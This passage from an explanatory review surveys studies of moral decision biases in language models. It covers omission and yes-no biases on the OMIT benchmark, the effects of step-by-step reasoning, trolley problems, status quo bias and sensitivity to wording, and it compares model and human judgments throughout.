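The direction of the 4.6-point gap could complicate this conclusion. If people leaned slightly towards "no", the models would show the same tendency more strongly. If people leaned towards "yes", as they often do in surveys, the models' bias would run the opposite way. Either way, such a small human tendency would be weak evidence that models learned to say "no" by copying people.

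The claim that models amplify omission bias also needs qualifying, because participants did not clearly show that bias in every study. In Study 1, they preferred inaction, but less strongly than the models did. Dolan reports that in Study 3 the models showed strong omission and yes–no biases and the participants did not. That could mean that people had little or no omission bias in that study's everyday dilemmas. 404 Media's figures also suggest little or no omission bias in people on the questions about helping others, since they chose the altruistic option about half the time whether that meant acting or not acting.

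These results don't contradict the earlier evidence for omission bias in people, since that bias is weaker in decisions than in judgments of blame, and many of these dilemmas asked for decisions. But "amplified" may not describe both studies. It fits Study 1, where the models had a stronger version of a bias that the participants shared, but possibly not Study 3, where the models may have had a bias that people answering the same questions did not.

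The mismatch between models and people in individual cases counts against the simple idea that models repeat the usual human verdict. A model could still have learned omission bias from human writing about other situations and applied it too widely. It would then be imitating a general human tendency without reproducing what people say about the particular case. This explanation is supported by the fact that the models' bias runs in the same direction as people's.

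Copying the most common human answer would explain the 99.25% figure only if most people helped in nearly every dilemma where helping required no action. But a human average of about half could also come from a mix of dilemmas, some in which most people helped and others in which most did not. A model that copied the majority would then help only in the first group, well short of 99.25% of the time. To tell which is true, we would need to compare people's and models' answers to each dilemma.

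### How far the results reach

Twenty-two dilemmas are a small sample of the moral problems people face. The choice of dilemmas also affects the size of the yes–no bias. Huang found that in newer models, wording has the largest effect when a model is nearly undecided and almost no effect when it strongly favours one option, so a set of easy questions would make even a very suggestible model look consistent.

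This complicates the comparison with people, because a model that chooses each option half the time is undecided, whereas a group that splits evenly may consist of people with firm views. Firm views are hard to shift by rewording a question, so the group's answers could be stable even if each member would be easily swayed on a question they found difficult. Asking the same people both versions of a question, and how sure they were of their answers, would help show whether models are more easily swayed by wording than people are or just less decided.

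The models also had to choose one of the required answers, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets a discussion of the options. A model that would otherwise have explained both sides may treat "no" as the more cautious choice. Letting models reply in their own words would test this, and Huang later did so with newer systems. The four models that Cheung and colleagues tested date from 2024, and later versions may not share their biases.

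The human comparison is also limited because Study 1's sample represented the United States, and people elsewhere may differ in how readily they act or put a group's interests before their own. A model could be more biased towards inaction than Americans and still resemble some other population. Its imitation of people would then be less unusual than the comparison suggests.

The studies measured the models' answers but not how those answers affect the people who receive them. Co-author Maximilian Maier told Dolan the team wanted to study this next. Maier also pointed to earlier research in which people rated a model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than an expert ethicist's, so users may not notice when the advice depends on how they phrased the question.

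## Do newer models, and models that reason first, still favour inaction?

Most of the models that researchers have tested since Cheung and colleagues' study still favour inaction when they must answer "yes" or "no" straight away, some much more strongly than others. When models reason step by step first, the average preference for inaction disappears, and a few models favour action instead. Much of this evidence comes from OMIT, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026.

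### How OMIT works

Lee and colleagues began with 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, an earlier collection. Each scenario offers two options, and the researchers identified which one amounted to doing nothing. They dropped 19 scenarios in which neither option clearly did, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to rewrite the rest as paired frames. They also dropped four scenarios whose rewrites were malformed, leaving 657.

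In the action frame, nobody has started the act, and the model must say whether to start it. In the omission frame, the same act is about to happen, and the model must say whether to stop it. The instructions to GPT-5 give the example of a debt to a relative who has since become rich. You haven't begun to repay it in the action frame, but in the omission frame you have scheduled a bank transfer that will go through tomorrow unless you cancel it. If somebody else is about to act, that person can't be the decision-maker's boss or commanding officer, because a model might then say "no" to stopping the act out of deference.

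The last step was to find scenarios on which ethical theories disagree. GPT-4.1-mini answered both frames of each scenario five times, each time with instructions to reason from a different theory:

- utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most well-being
- deontology, which requires people to follow rules that everyone could follow
- virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do
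- care ethics, which puts relationships and dependants first
- contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Lee and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of these simulated philosophers favoured one outcome in both frames and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome in both. That left 218 scenarios. The later tests did not use the simulated philosophers.

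The earlier example of the injured deer shows how the scoring works. In the action frame, your friend will act only if you tell them to, while in the omission frame they will act unless you stop them.

| Have the waiting friend put the deer down? | Stop the friend who is about to do it? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both frames | Frame-consistent |
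| No | Yes | Goes on suffering in both frames | Frame-consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first frame, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first frame, suffers in the second | Action bias |

The omission rate is the share of scenarios in which a model says "no" twice, and the action rate is the share in which it says "yes" twice. The frame-consistent rate is the share in which it favours the same outcome both times. The three rates add up to 1.

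A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have an omission rate of 0.25 and an action rate of 0.25. An omission rate therefore shows a preference for inaction only if it is higher than the action rate.

### Which models favour inaction?

Lee and colleagues tested eight models in their main experiment and five more in a supplement. They told each model to answer only "yes" or "no". The last column of the table is the omission rate minus the action rate, so a positive number means the model leaned towards inaction.

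| Model | Omission rate | Action rate | Frame-consistent rate | Lean towards inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | +0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | +0.441 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | +0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | +0.252 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | +0.190 |
| GLM-4.6 * | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.725 | +0.229 |
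| DeepSeek Chat * | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.762 | +0.202 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 * | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.817 | +0.174 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | +0.151 |
| Grok 4.3 * | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.734 | −0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | +0.064 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | −0.164 |
| GPT-4o * | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.853 | −0.027 |

(An asterisk marks the five additional models.)

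Ten of the 13 models leaned towards inaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was inconsistent in only 40 scenarios, but in 39 of them it chose inaction twice. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned clearly towards action. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 also leaned towards action, but only by about six scenarios each, which could easily be chance.

Cheung and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred inaction, but it shows no such preference in OMIT. The scenarios differ, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests. Even so, a strong general reluctance to act should have appeared in both.

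Larger models had lower omission rates than smaller ones from the same family. The rate fell from 0.550 to 0.298 between the two Gemma models, from 0.491 to 0.110 between the two Llamas, and from 0.274 to 0.165 between the two Qwens. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o fit the pattern, although OpenAI hasn't published their sizes. Lee and colleagues don't present this as a general law, because models in a family can differ in their training as well as their size.

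This fall makes more sense if smaller models have a crude tendency, such as preferring "no", and larger ones respond more to the consequences of each answer. It would be surprising if models simply copied omission bias from human writing. Larger models usually predict human text better, and Simmons found that they tended to be better at reproducing a political group's moral language, so they should reproduce a human bias at least as well.

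### What the omission rate leaves open

Lee and colleagues didn't give the scenarios to people, so their results can't show whether models amplify a human bias. People might choose inaction twice in 5% of these scenarios or in 50%.

The researchers' choice of scenarios also raises the omission rate. For the eight main models, the rate averaged about 0.30 on the selected scenarios, 0.17 on a random sample of all 657, and 0.12 on a random sample of those left out. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.179 on the selected scenarios and 0.083 on the random sample of all 657. The selection served Lee and colleagues' purpose, which was to find scenarios that would expose the bias. On moral questions in general, models probably show omission bias much less often than the table's figures suggest.

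A more serious problem is the one noted earlier, that "no" means inaction in every question, and the overlap turns out to be complete. Let *a* be the share of "yes" answers in the action frame and *b* the share in the omission frame. A little algebra shows that

omission rate − action rate = 1 − *a* − *b*

The right-hand side also equals the overall share of "no" answers minus the share of "yes" answers. In OMIT, a lean towards inaction and a lean towards the word "no" are therefore measured by the same number, so no analysis of the answers can separate them.

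There is good reason to suspect that at least one model's apparent preference for inaction reflects a bias toward the word "no", since Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias toward "no" with its reasoning mode off. GPT-4o, the only model without a "no" bias in the early draft of Cheung and colleagues' paper, has the lowest omission rate in OMIT. Rerunning the benchmark with neutral letters in place of "yes" and "no" would show how much of the preference is for inaction rather than for the word "no".

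### Does thinking first remove the bias?

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that made the eight main models write something before their final answer. The table gives the average rates.

| Prompt | Omission rate | Action rate | Frame-consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
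| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Thinking step by step lowered the omission rate in all eight models and more than doubled the average action rate, making the two rates practically equal. The average lean towards inaction disappeared, but most of the inconsistency remained. Models that answered at once favoured different outcomes in the two frames in 36% of scenarios, compared with 28% for models that reasoned first.

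Some models overcorrected, such as Gemma 3 27B, which went from favouring inaction by 25 percentage points to favouring action by 20. Others still favoured inaction, including GPT-4o mini, by 21 points. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent of the eight models when it answered at once, but its consistency rate fell from 0.844 to 0.748 when it reasoned first.

Under the prompt that asked for a principle, the model first stated its general moral position in one sentence, without using "yes", "no" or the verb in the question, and then applied that position to the question. Llama 3.1 8B accounts for most of the difference between this prompt and ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Its omission rate rose from 0.491 to 0.896, perhaps because such a small model had trouble following the instructions. Without Llama, the average omission rate is about 0.11 under both prompts.

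The two prompts that raised the omission rate both asked for a tentative answer first. One then asked the model to argue for the opposite, a technique psychologists proposed for correcting people's judgments, and raised the rate from 0.300 to 0.404. The other asked the model to imagine the default reversed. It raised the rate in every model, and from 0.063 to 0.683 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though it draws attention directly to the feature of the situation that shouldn't matter.

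### Derivation or rationalisation?

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model facing a hard choice tends to say "no" too early, and that any reasoning it does afterwards defends that answer. They suggest that if the same model reasons first, it can decide which outcome it favours and then work out whether "yes" or "no" would bring it about.

The account explains why answering first doesn't lower the omission rate, but not why the rate rose. A model that stuck to its first answer would have roughly the same omission rate as when it answers at once. Models that began with "yes" may have argued for the opposite and switched to "no", while those that began with "no" kept their answer. They would then be revising their answers in only one direction, which is different from defending a first answer. Or the longer prompt may have produced more "no" answers from the start. Comparing the tentative answers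 with the final ones would show which explanation is right.

Llama 3.1 70B's answers to one dilemma show what successful reasoning looks like. In the dilemma, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When the model answered at once, it answered "no" both to reporting the colleague and to withdrawing a report that was about to go in. When it reasoned step by step, its reasoning cited the patients' need for the medicine in both frames, and it answered "no" to reporting and "yes" to withdrawing the report. The two frames were separate requests, so the model couldn't have used its first answer to make the second consistent.

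Reasoning first didn't always make a model consistent. Lee and colleagues followed up 517 cases in which a model had chosen inaction twice when it answered immediately. With step-by-step reasoning, the model became consistent in 270 of them (52%), still chose inaction twice in 174 (34%), and chose action twice in 73 (14%).

The 270 cases support derivation, because a model that only had a habit of choosing inaction would not be expected to answer "no" in one frame and "yes" in the other. The 73 cases count against it, because someone applying a principle to the deer's suffering would not both ask a waiting friend to put the deer down and stop a friend who was about to do so.

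The reasoning mentioned moral principles, duties or named theories in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 62% of those that switched to action twice, compared with 45% of those where the model kept choosing inaction. Principles therefore came up more often when the answer changed, but about equally often whether or not the change made the answers consistent.

Lee and colleagues' comparison doesn't control for the extra writing, and a model might do better after producing a few hundred words on any subject. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) includes such a control in a study of a related problem, models acting against their own moral judgment. Asking the open models Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 to think about what was at stake brought their choices closer to their judgments than a non-moral task of the same length did. In OLMo 3, naming the relevant moral norm accounted for about a third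 of the effect, though the estimate is rough (18% to 64%). So the content of the reasoning seems to matter as well as its length, at least in those two models.

### Models with a built-in reasoning mode

Developers now build reasoning modes into their models. Like a step-by-step prompt, a reasoning mode makes the model write out its thinking before it answers. Users can often switch it off, so researchers can compare the same model's answers with the mode on and off.

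Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model answered every scenario three times with reasoning and three times without, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict, and the named theory changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

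When Madur repeated a question under identical settings, the label varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, and the verdict varied in up to 7. Much of the apparent effect of reasoning could therefore be ordinary variation, including the new reasons for an old verdict that might look like rationalisation.

Madur found weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more, as one would expect if they were responding to the same reasons. On the 21 scenarios where the five models had disagreed, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. This result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, and in four scenarios where the models had been unanimous, one model disagreed after reasoning.

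Madur's study has no paired action and omission frames, so it can't measure omission bias. Its models also did very different amounts of reasoning. Claude averaged 33 tokens per answer, a sentence or two, while Qwen averaged 2,639.

Huang had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 5, which did no reasoning in 99% of its answers when set to low effort. A study that finds reasoning makes no difference may therefore have tested a model that didn't reason.

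When models did reason at length, reversing the question usually had less effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 moved 0.70 towards zero, mostly because its bias towards the word "no" weakened. Claude Opus 5's score moved 0.28 towards zero. This offers another explanation of Lee and colleagues' results. Step-by-step reasoning may lower the omission rate partly by weakening a model's bias towards a word, rather than by making it consider more carefully whether to act.

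Reasoning doesn't remove every bias of this kind. GPT-5.6 Luna's overall score stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level of effort. Behind that steady figure, a preference for approving whatever the question proposed fell from 0.42 to 0.22. (Even the 0.42 depends on the question. It shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 when Huang reversed the whole question and not just the verb.)

### Testing for omission bias without "yes" and "no"

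Huang's data also allow a rough check on whether newer models favour inaction when they answer with numbers instead of words. Models rated on a numerical scale how acceptable it was to take the cost–benefit course and how acceptable it was to follow a moral rule. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives a score between −1 and 1. Some dilemmas come in two versions. In the action version, the cost–benefit course requires somebody to act, and in the omission version, it follows from doing nothing. A model that favours inaction should give the cost–benefit course a higher score in the omission version.

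Huang tested ten models on a medical dilemma, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and found no overall preference for inaction. The average difference between the two versions of the dilemma was almost exactly zero.

In a dilemma about an endowment, all 23 scored higher in the omission version, by an average of 0.58. The two versions probably differ in more than who has to act, so this gap may not reflect a strong omission bias. When Huang changed the omission version so that the protagonist had to actively decide by signing a board resolution, most scores barely changed, with a median fall of 0.06. If the need to act explained the gap of 0.58, the scores should have fallen much further.

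Claude Opus 5 was the clear exception. With reasoning off, its score fell from 0.43 to −0.46 when the protagonist had to sign. With maximum reasoning, it fell from 0.42 to −0.29. One of the newest models in the study therefore seems to strongly favour inaction in this dilemma, and long reasoning weakened this only a little. In the medicine dilemma, Opus 5 instead rated the cost–benefit course higher in the action version.

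Two dilemmas are far too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that newer models vary from case to case and don't share a general preference for doing nothing.

Huang also asked models to say in their own words what they would do. Of the 23,035 replies, 97.5% committed to one course, although models might be expected to avoid committing themselves if they fall back on "no" because a forced choice makes them cautious. A separate model classified 14,139 replies as choosing the cost–benefit course and 8,478 as choosing the rule. The cost–benefit course required action in 14 of the 20 dilemmas. Even if models chose it in every reply to the other six, they must have chosen to act in at least about 45% of their replies to those 14. By contrast, Cheung and colleagues' older models usually endorsed doing nothing when they answered a similar set of dilemmas.

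### When models favour acting

In trolley problems, models are often more likely to act than people are. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 problems from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game that records its players' votes. The models chose to pull the lever 66% of the time when the prompt mentioned no ethical theory.

That figure changed a lot when the prompt told the models which values to follow. It was 82% under utilitarianism, 63% under deontology, 44% under "safety first" and 31% under loyalty to family. Switching on reasoning raised the rate by 7 percentage points in both Qwen and Gemini. Step-by-step reasoning moved most of the models in OMIT in the same direction.

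A rate of 66% doesn't mean that the models prefer action itself, since pulling the lever in the standard problem also saves more lives. A fair test would add a second frame in which the trolley is already heading for the one person and the lever would send it towards the five. A model that answers only by the number of lives saved would then answer "no" to pulling the lever. In cases like this, a strong preference for one outcome can hide a weaker preference for inaction. OMIT consists of contested scenarios, where the outcomes are harder to rank, so a weak preference for inaction is more likely to affect the answer.

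Some of the 27 problems are also poor tests. In one, as Ding and colleagues print it, a trolley rolls on forever because of a construction error, and the text doesn't say what pulling the lever would do.

Comparing the models with the game's players is more informative. In the standard problem, every model pulled the lever, as did 73% of the roughly 15 million players who voted. The models amplified a human preference for acting, as we would expect if they always gave the most common human answer. These problems are so famous that the models may well have memorised that answer. Madur raises the same worry about the switch case, in which all five of the newer models judged it permissible to pull the lever.

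Copying the majority doesn't explain the rest of the results. Every model was willing to pull the lever to sacrifice itself and save five people, but only 38% of players were. (Ding and colleagues' discussion puts public support for self-sacrifice at 82%, which contradicts the votes they list.) Across all the problems, even the models that agreed most with the players matched the majority only 59% of the time.

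*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports a similar gap with a different group of people. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian participants had already answered in Persian or in a second language. In one of them, the options were to push a man in front of the trolley, to flip a switch, or to do nothing. Both models flipped the switch, while 39.2% of the participants did nothing, 34% flipped the switch and 26.9% pushed the man.

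When the only choices were to push the man or not, both models refused. Most of the Persian and English respondents also refused, although more than a third would have pushed him. Whether the models acted therefore depended on what the act was. A general reluctance to act would have led them to do nothing in the first problem too, and simply choosing whatever saved the most lives would have led them to push in the second.

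In six other scenarios, people and models rated the morality of two actions and of doing nothing on a scale from 1 to 7. People mostly gave inaction the lowest possible rating, and ChatGPT gave it a 1 every time. Claude Sonnet was more lenient, and rated inaction above both actions in two scenarios. One was about torturing a kidnapper to find abducted children, and the other was about giving up an employee to save the others. The actions in both were so brutal that Claude Sonnet could have preferred doing nothing without being biased towards inaction.

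These results rest on very little data from the models, which answered through their ordinary web pages at default settings. The researchers also tested later versions of both chatbots. ChatGPT 5 made the same choice as ChatGPT 4 in 82.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Sonnet 3.5 in 70.6%. Some of the changes may reflect real differences between versions, but a single version can also change its answer when asked the same question twice.

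## Are models swayed by the same wordings that sway people?

Models share several human framing effects, but they also react to details that people would probably ignore, and some models miss changes in meaning that people notice at once. If a model imitates human judgments, its answers should change when, and only when, people's answers change. Researchers have tested both parts of this prediction.

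### Shared effects and how to measure them

*A moral Turing test* compared how 30 people and two early OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, responded to 60 scenarios from earlier psychology experiments. In the "personal" dilemmas, the respondent would harm somebody directly, as in pushing the man off the footbridge. In the "impersonal" ones, the harm was less direct, as in pulling the switch. Both the people and the models approved of the sacrifice less often in personal dilemmas. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in people, 2.23 in davinci-002 and 12.11 in davinci-003.

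The last figure mostly reflects how little the model's answers varied, rather than enormous amplification. An approval rate can change by at most 100 percentage points, so if the difference was 12.11 times the spread of the answers, that spread was at most about 8 points. People disagree with one another, which makes their spread larger and their *d* smaller.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, studied people's tendency to blame a machine more than a human driver for the same accident. They wrote a new story in which a car suddenly changes lane, and either a supermarket's driver or a fully automated vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. They asked 259 Chinese participants, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to rate blame from 1 to 10.

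| | Blame for the machine | Blame for the human driver | Gap in points | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Both models amplified the human bias as measured by effect size (*d*), and GPT-4's effect was about five times the human one. In scale points, GPT-4's gap was about twice the human gap, while GPT-3.5's was smaller than people's.

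GPT-4 blamed the machine almost exactly as much as people did but blamed the human driver less, so its gap between the two was larger. This could come from an exaggerated prejudice against machines, or from a principle, such as that a driver who swerves to avoid a collision has done nothing wrong.

The questions weren't quite parallel either. Respondents rated the human driver alone but rated the automated system together with its manufacturer, and there may be good reason to hold a company responsible for its product. In another experiment, Chu and colleagues asked about the car alone, using four accidents from an earlier American study. GPT-3.5 held the car less responsible than a human driver in all four and GPT-4 did so in two, whereas the American participants held it more responsible. The Americans also rated the car's actions as more intentional than a human driver's, while the models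 mostly rated them less intentional.

Chu and colleagues suggest that people and models reach the same bias by different mechanisms. Psychologists have proposed that people blame machines more because harm by a machine provokes stronger negative feelings, seems more intentional, or comes from something without human agency. But the researchers doubt that models feel anything, and the models rated harm by a machine as less intentional and didn't mention the car's agency when giving their reasons. Chu and colleagues also argue that models would have matched people more consistently if they were simply repeating human biases.

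That argument works against the idea that a model copies human verdicts one by one, but it is weaker if the model has absorbed several human attitudes. People express distrust of driverless cars, and they also write that computer programs have no intentions. A model could have learned both attitudes and combined them in a way that few people do.

### A preference for existing policies

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested models for another human tendency, status quo bias, which is a preference for whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example from the study. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and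 the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, which set emissions against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps and ran each version once with a new policy and once with an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 replies, which a separate model classified. The chatbots supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new.

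Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes the chatbots as 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The overall percentages give a ratio of

(0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66) ≈ 4.5

The published 7.5 is probably higher because the researchers' analysis took account of differences between scenarios. The probability itself only doubled.

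The pattern held whether the existing policy helped or harmed the climate, so a general attitude to climate policy can't explain it. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 behaved similarly. But a chatbot that rejected whatever the user proposed would also have opposed both adopting and repealing the turbine policy. Repealing a policy may also waste money already spent or upset people who have planned around it, so the two versions differ in more than wording, and part of the preference may be reasonable.

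*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) adapts a 1988 experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser for language models. Simulated agents divided a budget between motorway and car safety programmes, with a different division presented as the current one each time. All the models favoured whichever division was presented as the current one, as people do, although GPT-4o did so less than the others.

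The consumer questions in the Waterloo study gave more mixed results. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes or home heating. Chatbots were about four times more likely to recommend an electric car to users who said their old car was electric, but they may only have been telling those users what they seemed to want to hear. In almost every region, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people there bought them. The researchers suggest that the training data may be out of date, in which case the chatbots were imitating what people used to do.

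### Labels, order and punctuation

A model's answer can also depend on features of a question that don't affect its meaning. Oh and Demberg used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They tested whether models kept the same choice across 16 versions of a prompt. The changes included the labels and order of the two options, the punctuation between sections, and whether the instructions ended in a question mark.

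The most consistent of the four models in this test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.61% of dilemmas. The other three did so in between 0% and 1.28%. Tossing a coin for each version would produce 16 matching answers in about 0.003% of dilemmas, so Llama's answers were far from random, but in most dilemmas its answer still changed at least once.

Mistral 7B changed its choice in 10% of dilemmas when the researchers swapped only the labels and in 78% when they swapped only the order. This suggests that it was mainly choosing by position. Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice more often when they swapped the labels (37%) than when they swapped the order (19%).

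Such preferences can create the appearance of moral values. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier Moral Machine study of language models had not balanced which outcomes were labelled "Case 1". Choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group about 75% of the time in dilemmas about the number of lives, and saved the pets about 75% of the time in dilemmas about people and pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favor larger groups over smaller ones and pets over people.

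Oh and Demberg also checked that the models understood the task by giving them easy cases, in which one option killed pedestrians and the other killed nobody. With the usual labels, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time on average, so its instability in the dilemmas can't come only from a failure to follow the instructions.

Llama's answers were steadier on some moral questions than on others. Oh and Demberg compared three versions of each dilemma at a time, so a model answering at random would be inconsistent in 75% of cases. Llama was inconsistent in 16% of choices between people and pets, 22% between larger and smaller groups, 59% between old and young, and 70% between men and women.

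The model's steady preferences are little evidence either way about imitation, because most people share them and there are good reasons for them. Its choices about age are more informative. People who took part in the Moral Machine clearly favoured sparing the young, so a model that had absorbed their verdicts should have done so consistently. Instead, its choices changed with labels and punctuation. Fine-tuning may have taught it not to discriminate by age, but a model with no settled view could still have declined to choose, or chosen without regard to such details.

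Oh and Demberg didn't give the altered prompts to people, but they cite earlier work in which typos and rearranged letters significantly changed models' answers. People's survey answers are known to withstand such changes. The order of options is less clear-cut, since it sometimes affects people too. People also don't seem to share models' lean towards "no".

### Irrelevant details and emotional context

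Psychologists have reported that the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise can influence people's moral judgments. Motivated by these findings, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues added morally irrelevant details to existing tests for language models (*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, 2026). The details shifted the models' judgments by more than 30%, even when the right answer was clear.

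So people are also swayed by irrelevant things, though the two cases may have little in common. A smell might change a person's mood without the person noticing. A model only reads a sentence, and it has learned from text in which writers usually mention things for a reason, so it might treat the detail as a clue about what the writer thinks of the act.

Emotional details have a more predictable effect. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on descriptions of the same act with a positive or negative emotion added. Positive emotions made the models judge the act more acceptable and negative emotions less acceptable, reversing up to 20% of their binary verdicts. The direction of the effect fits a theory that people often treat their feelings as evidence when they evaluate something. The researchers suggest that models may have learned the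 association between emotional words and moral verdicts from text, without reasoning about emotions at all.

More capable models were less susceptible to wording, and larger models had lower omission rates. Both findings are hard to explain by simple imitation. But GPT-4 showed the blame bias more consistently than GPT-3.5, so greater capability doesn't seem to change all human-like biases in the same direction.

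Added context can be a good reason to change a moral verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), researchers added information about consequences, emotions or relationships to scenarios about breaking a moral rule. Most of the additions made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and information about consequences had the largest average effect. A person who reasons their way to a verdict should also take consequences into account. To call such a shift a bias, researchers need to show that the added information gives no reason to change the verdict.

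### Small changes that alter the meaning

Most of these experiments changed the description of a choice while trying to keep the choice itself the same. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) instead changed the meaning while keeping almost all the words. Their experiment can therefore help distinguish imitating human judgments from imitating wording. A model that imitates judgments should change its verdict when people would change theirs, while one that imitates wording should give similar verdicts to similar sentences, whatever they mean.

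Dillion and colleagues compared people's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios with GPT-3.5's ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match. Some researchers took this as a sign that models could replace human participants in certain experiments. Schröder and colleagues, responding to the study, suspected that the correlation depended on familiar wording.

The researchers chose 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each, sometimes changing only one letter. They then recruited Americans online and randomly assigned each to rate either the original or the rewritten set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The final sample had 374 people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur each rated the scenarios ten times. Centaur is a version of Llama that its developers had trained further on about 10 million human responses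 from 160 psychology experiments. The researchers told both the people and the models that strange words were not errors.

The table gives average ratings for five of the scenarios, before and after rewriting.

| Original and rewritten scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him / to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
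| Closing a lift door before an elderly *neighbour* / *mosquito* can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| *Taking a shortcut* / *running* on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray *cats* / *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o mini rated running a marathon to win as harshly as cheating in one. It responded to some changes, such as replacing cats with rats, but usually much less than people did. The next table summarises all 30 scenarios.

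| | Average change in rating | Correlation between original and rewritten ratings | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

All four models agreed almost perfectly with people on the original scenarios and much less on the rewritten ones. GPT-4o mini rated the two versions almost identically. We would expect these results if models imitate wording. They count against models imitating people's judgments, because those judgments changed between versions, and equally against models working out verdicts from reasons, because that requires noticing whether the prisoners are guilty.

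The evidence is more mixed for Llama and Centaur, which responded to meaning, but not in the way people did. Their ratings changed a little over half as much as people's. After correction for multiple comparisons, the correlation between each model's ratings of the original and rewritten versions did not differ significantly from the human correlation. But a more sensitive test did find a difference. When Schröder and colleagues used the original ratings to predict the ratings of the rewritten versions, separate lines for people and models fitted significantly better than a shared line.

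Centaur is especially relevant to imitation because its developers trained it to reproduce human choices, using millions of examples of how people behave in experiments. It did no better than ordinary Llama on these scenarios, so this training had not taught it how people would judge an unfamiliar act.

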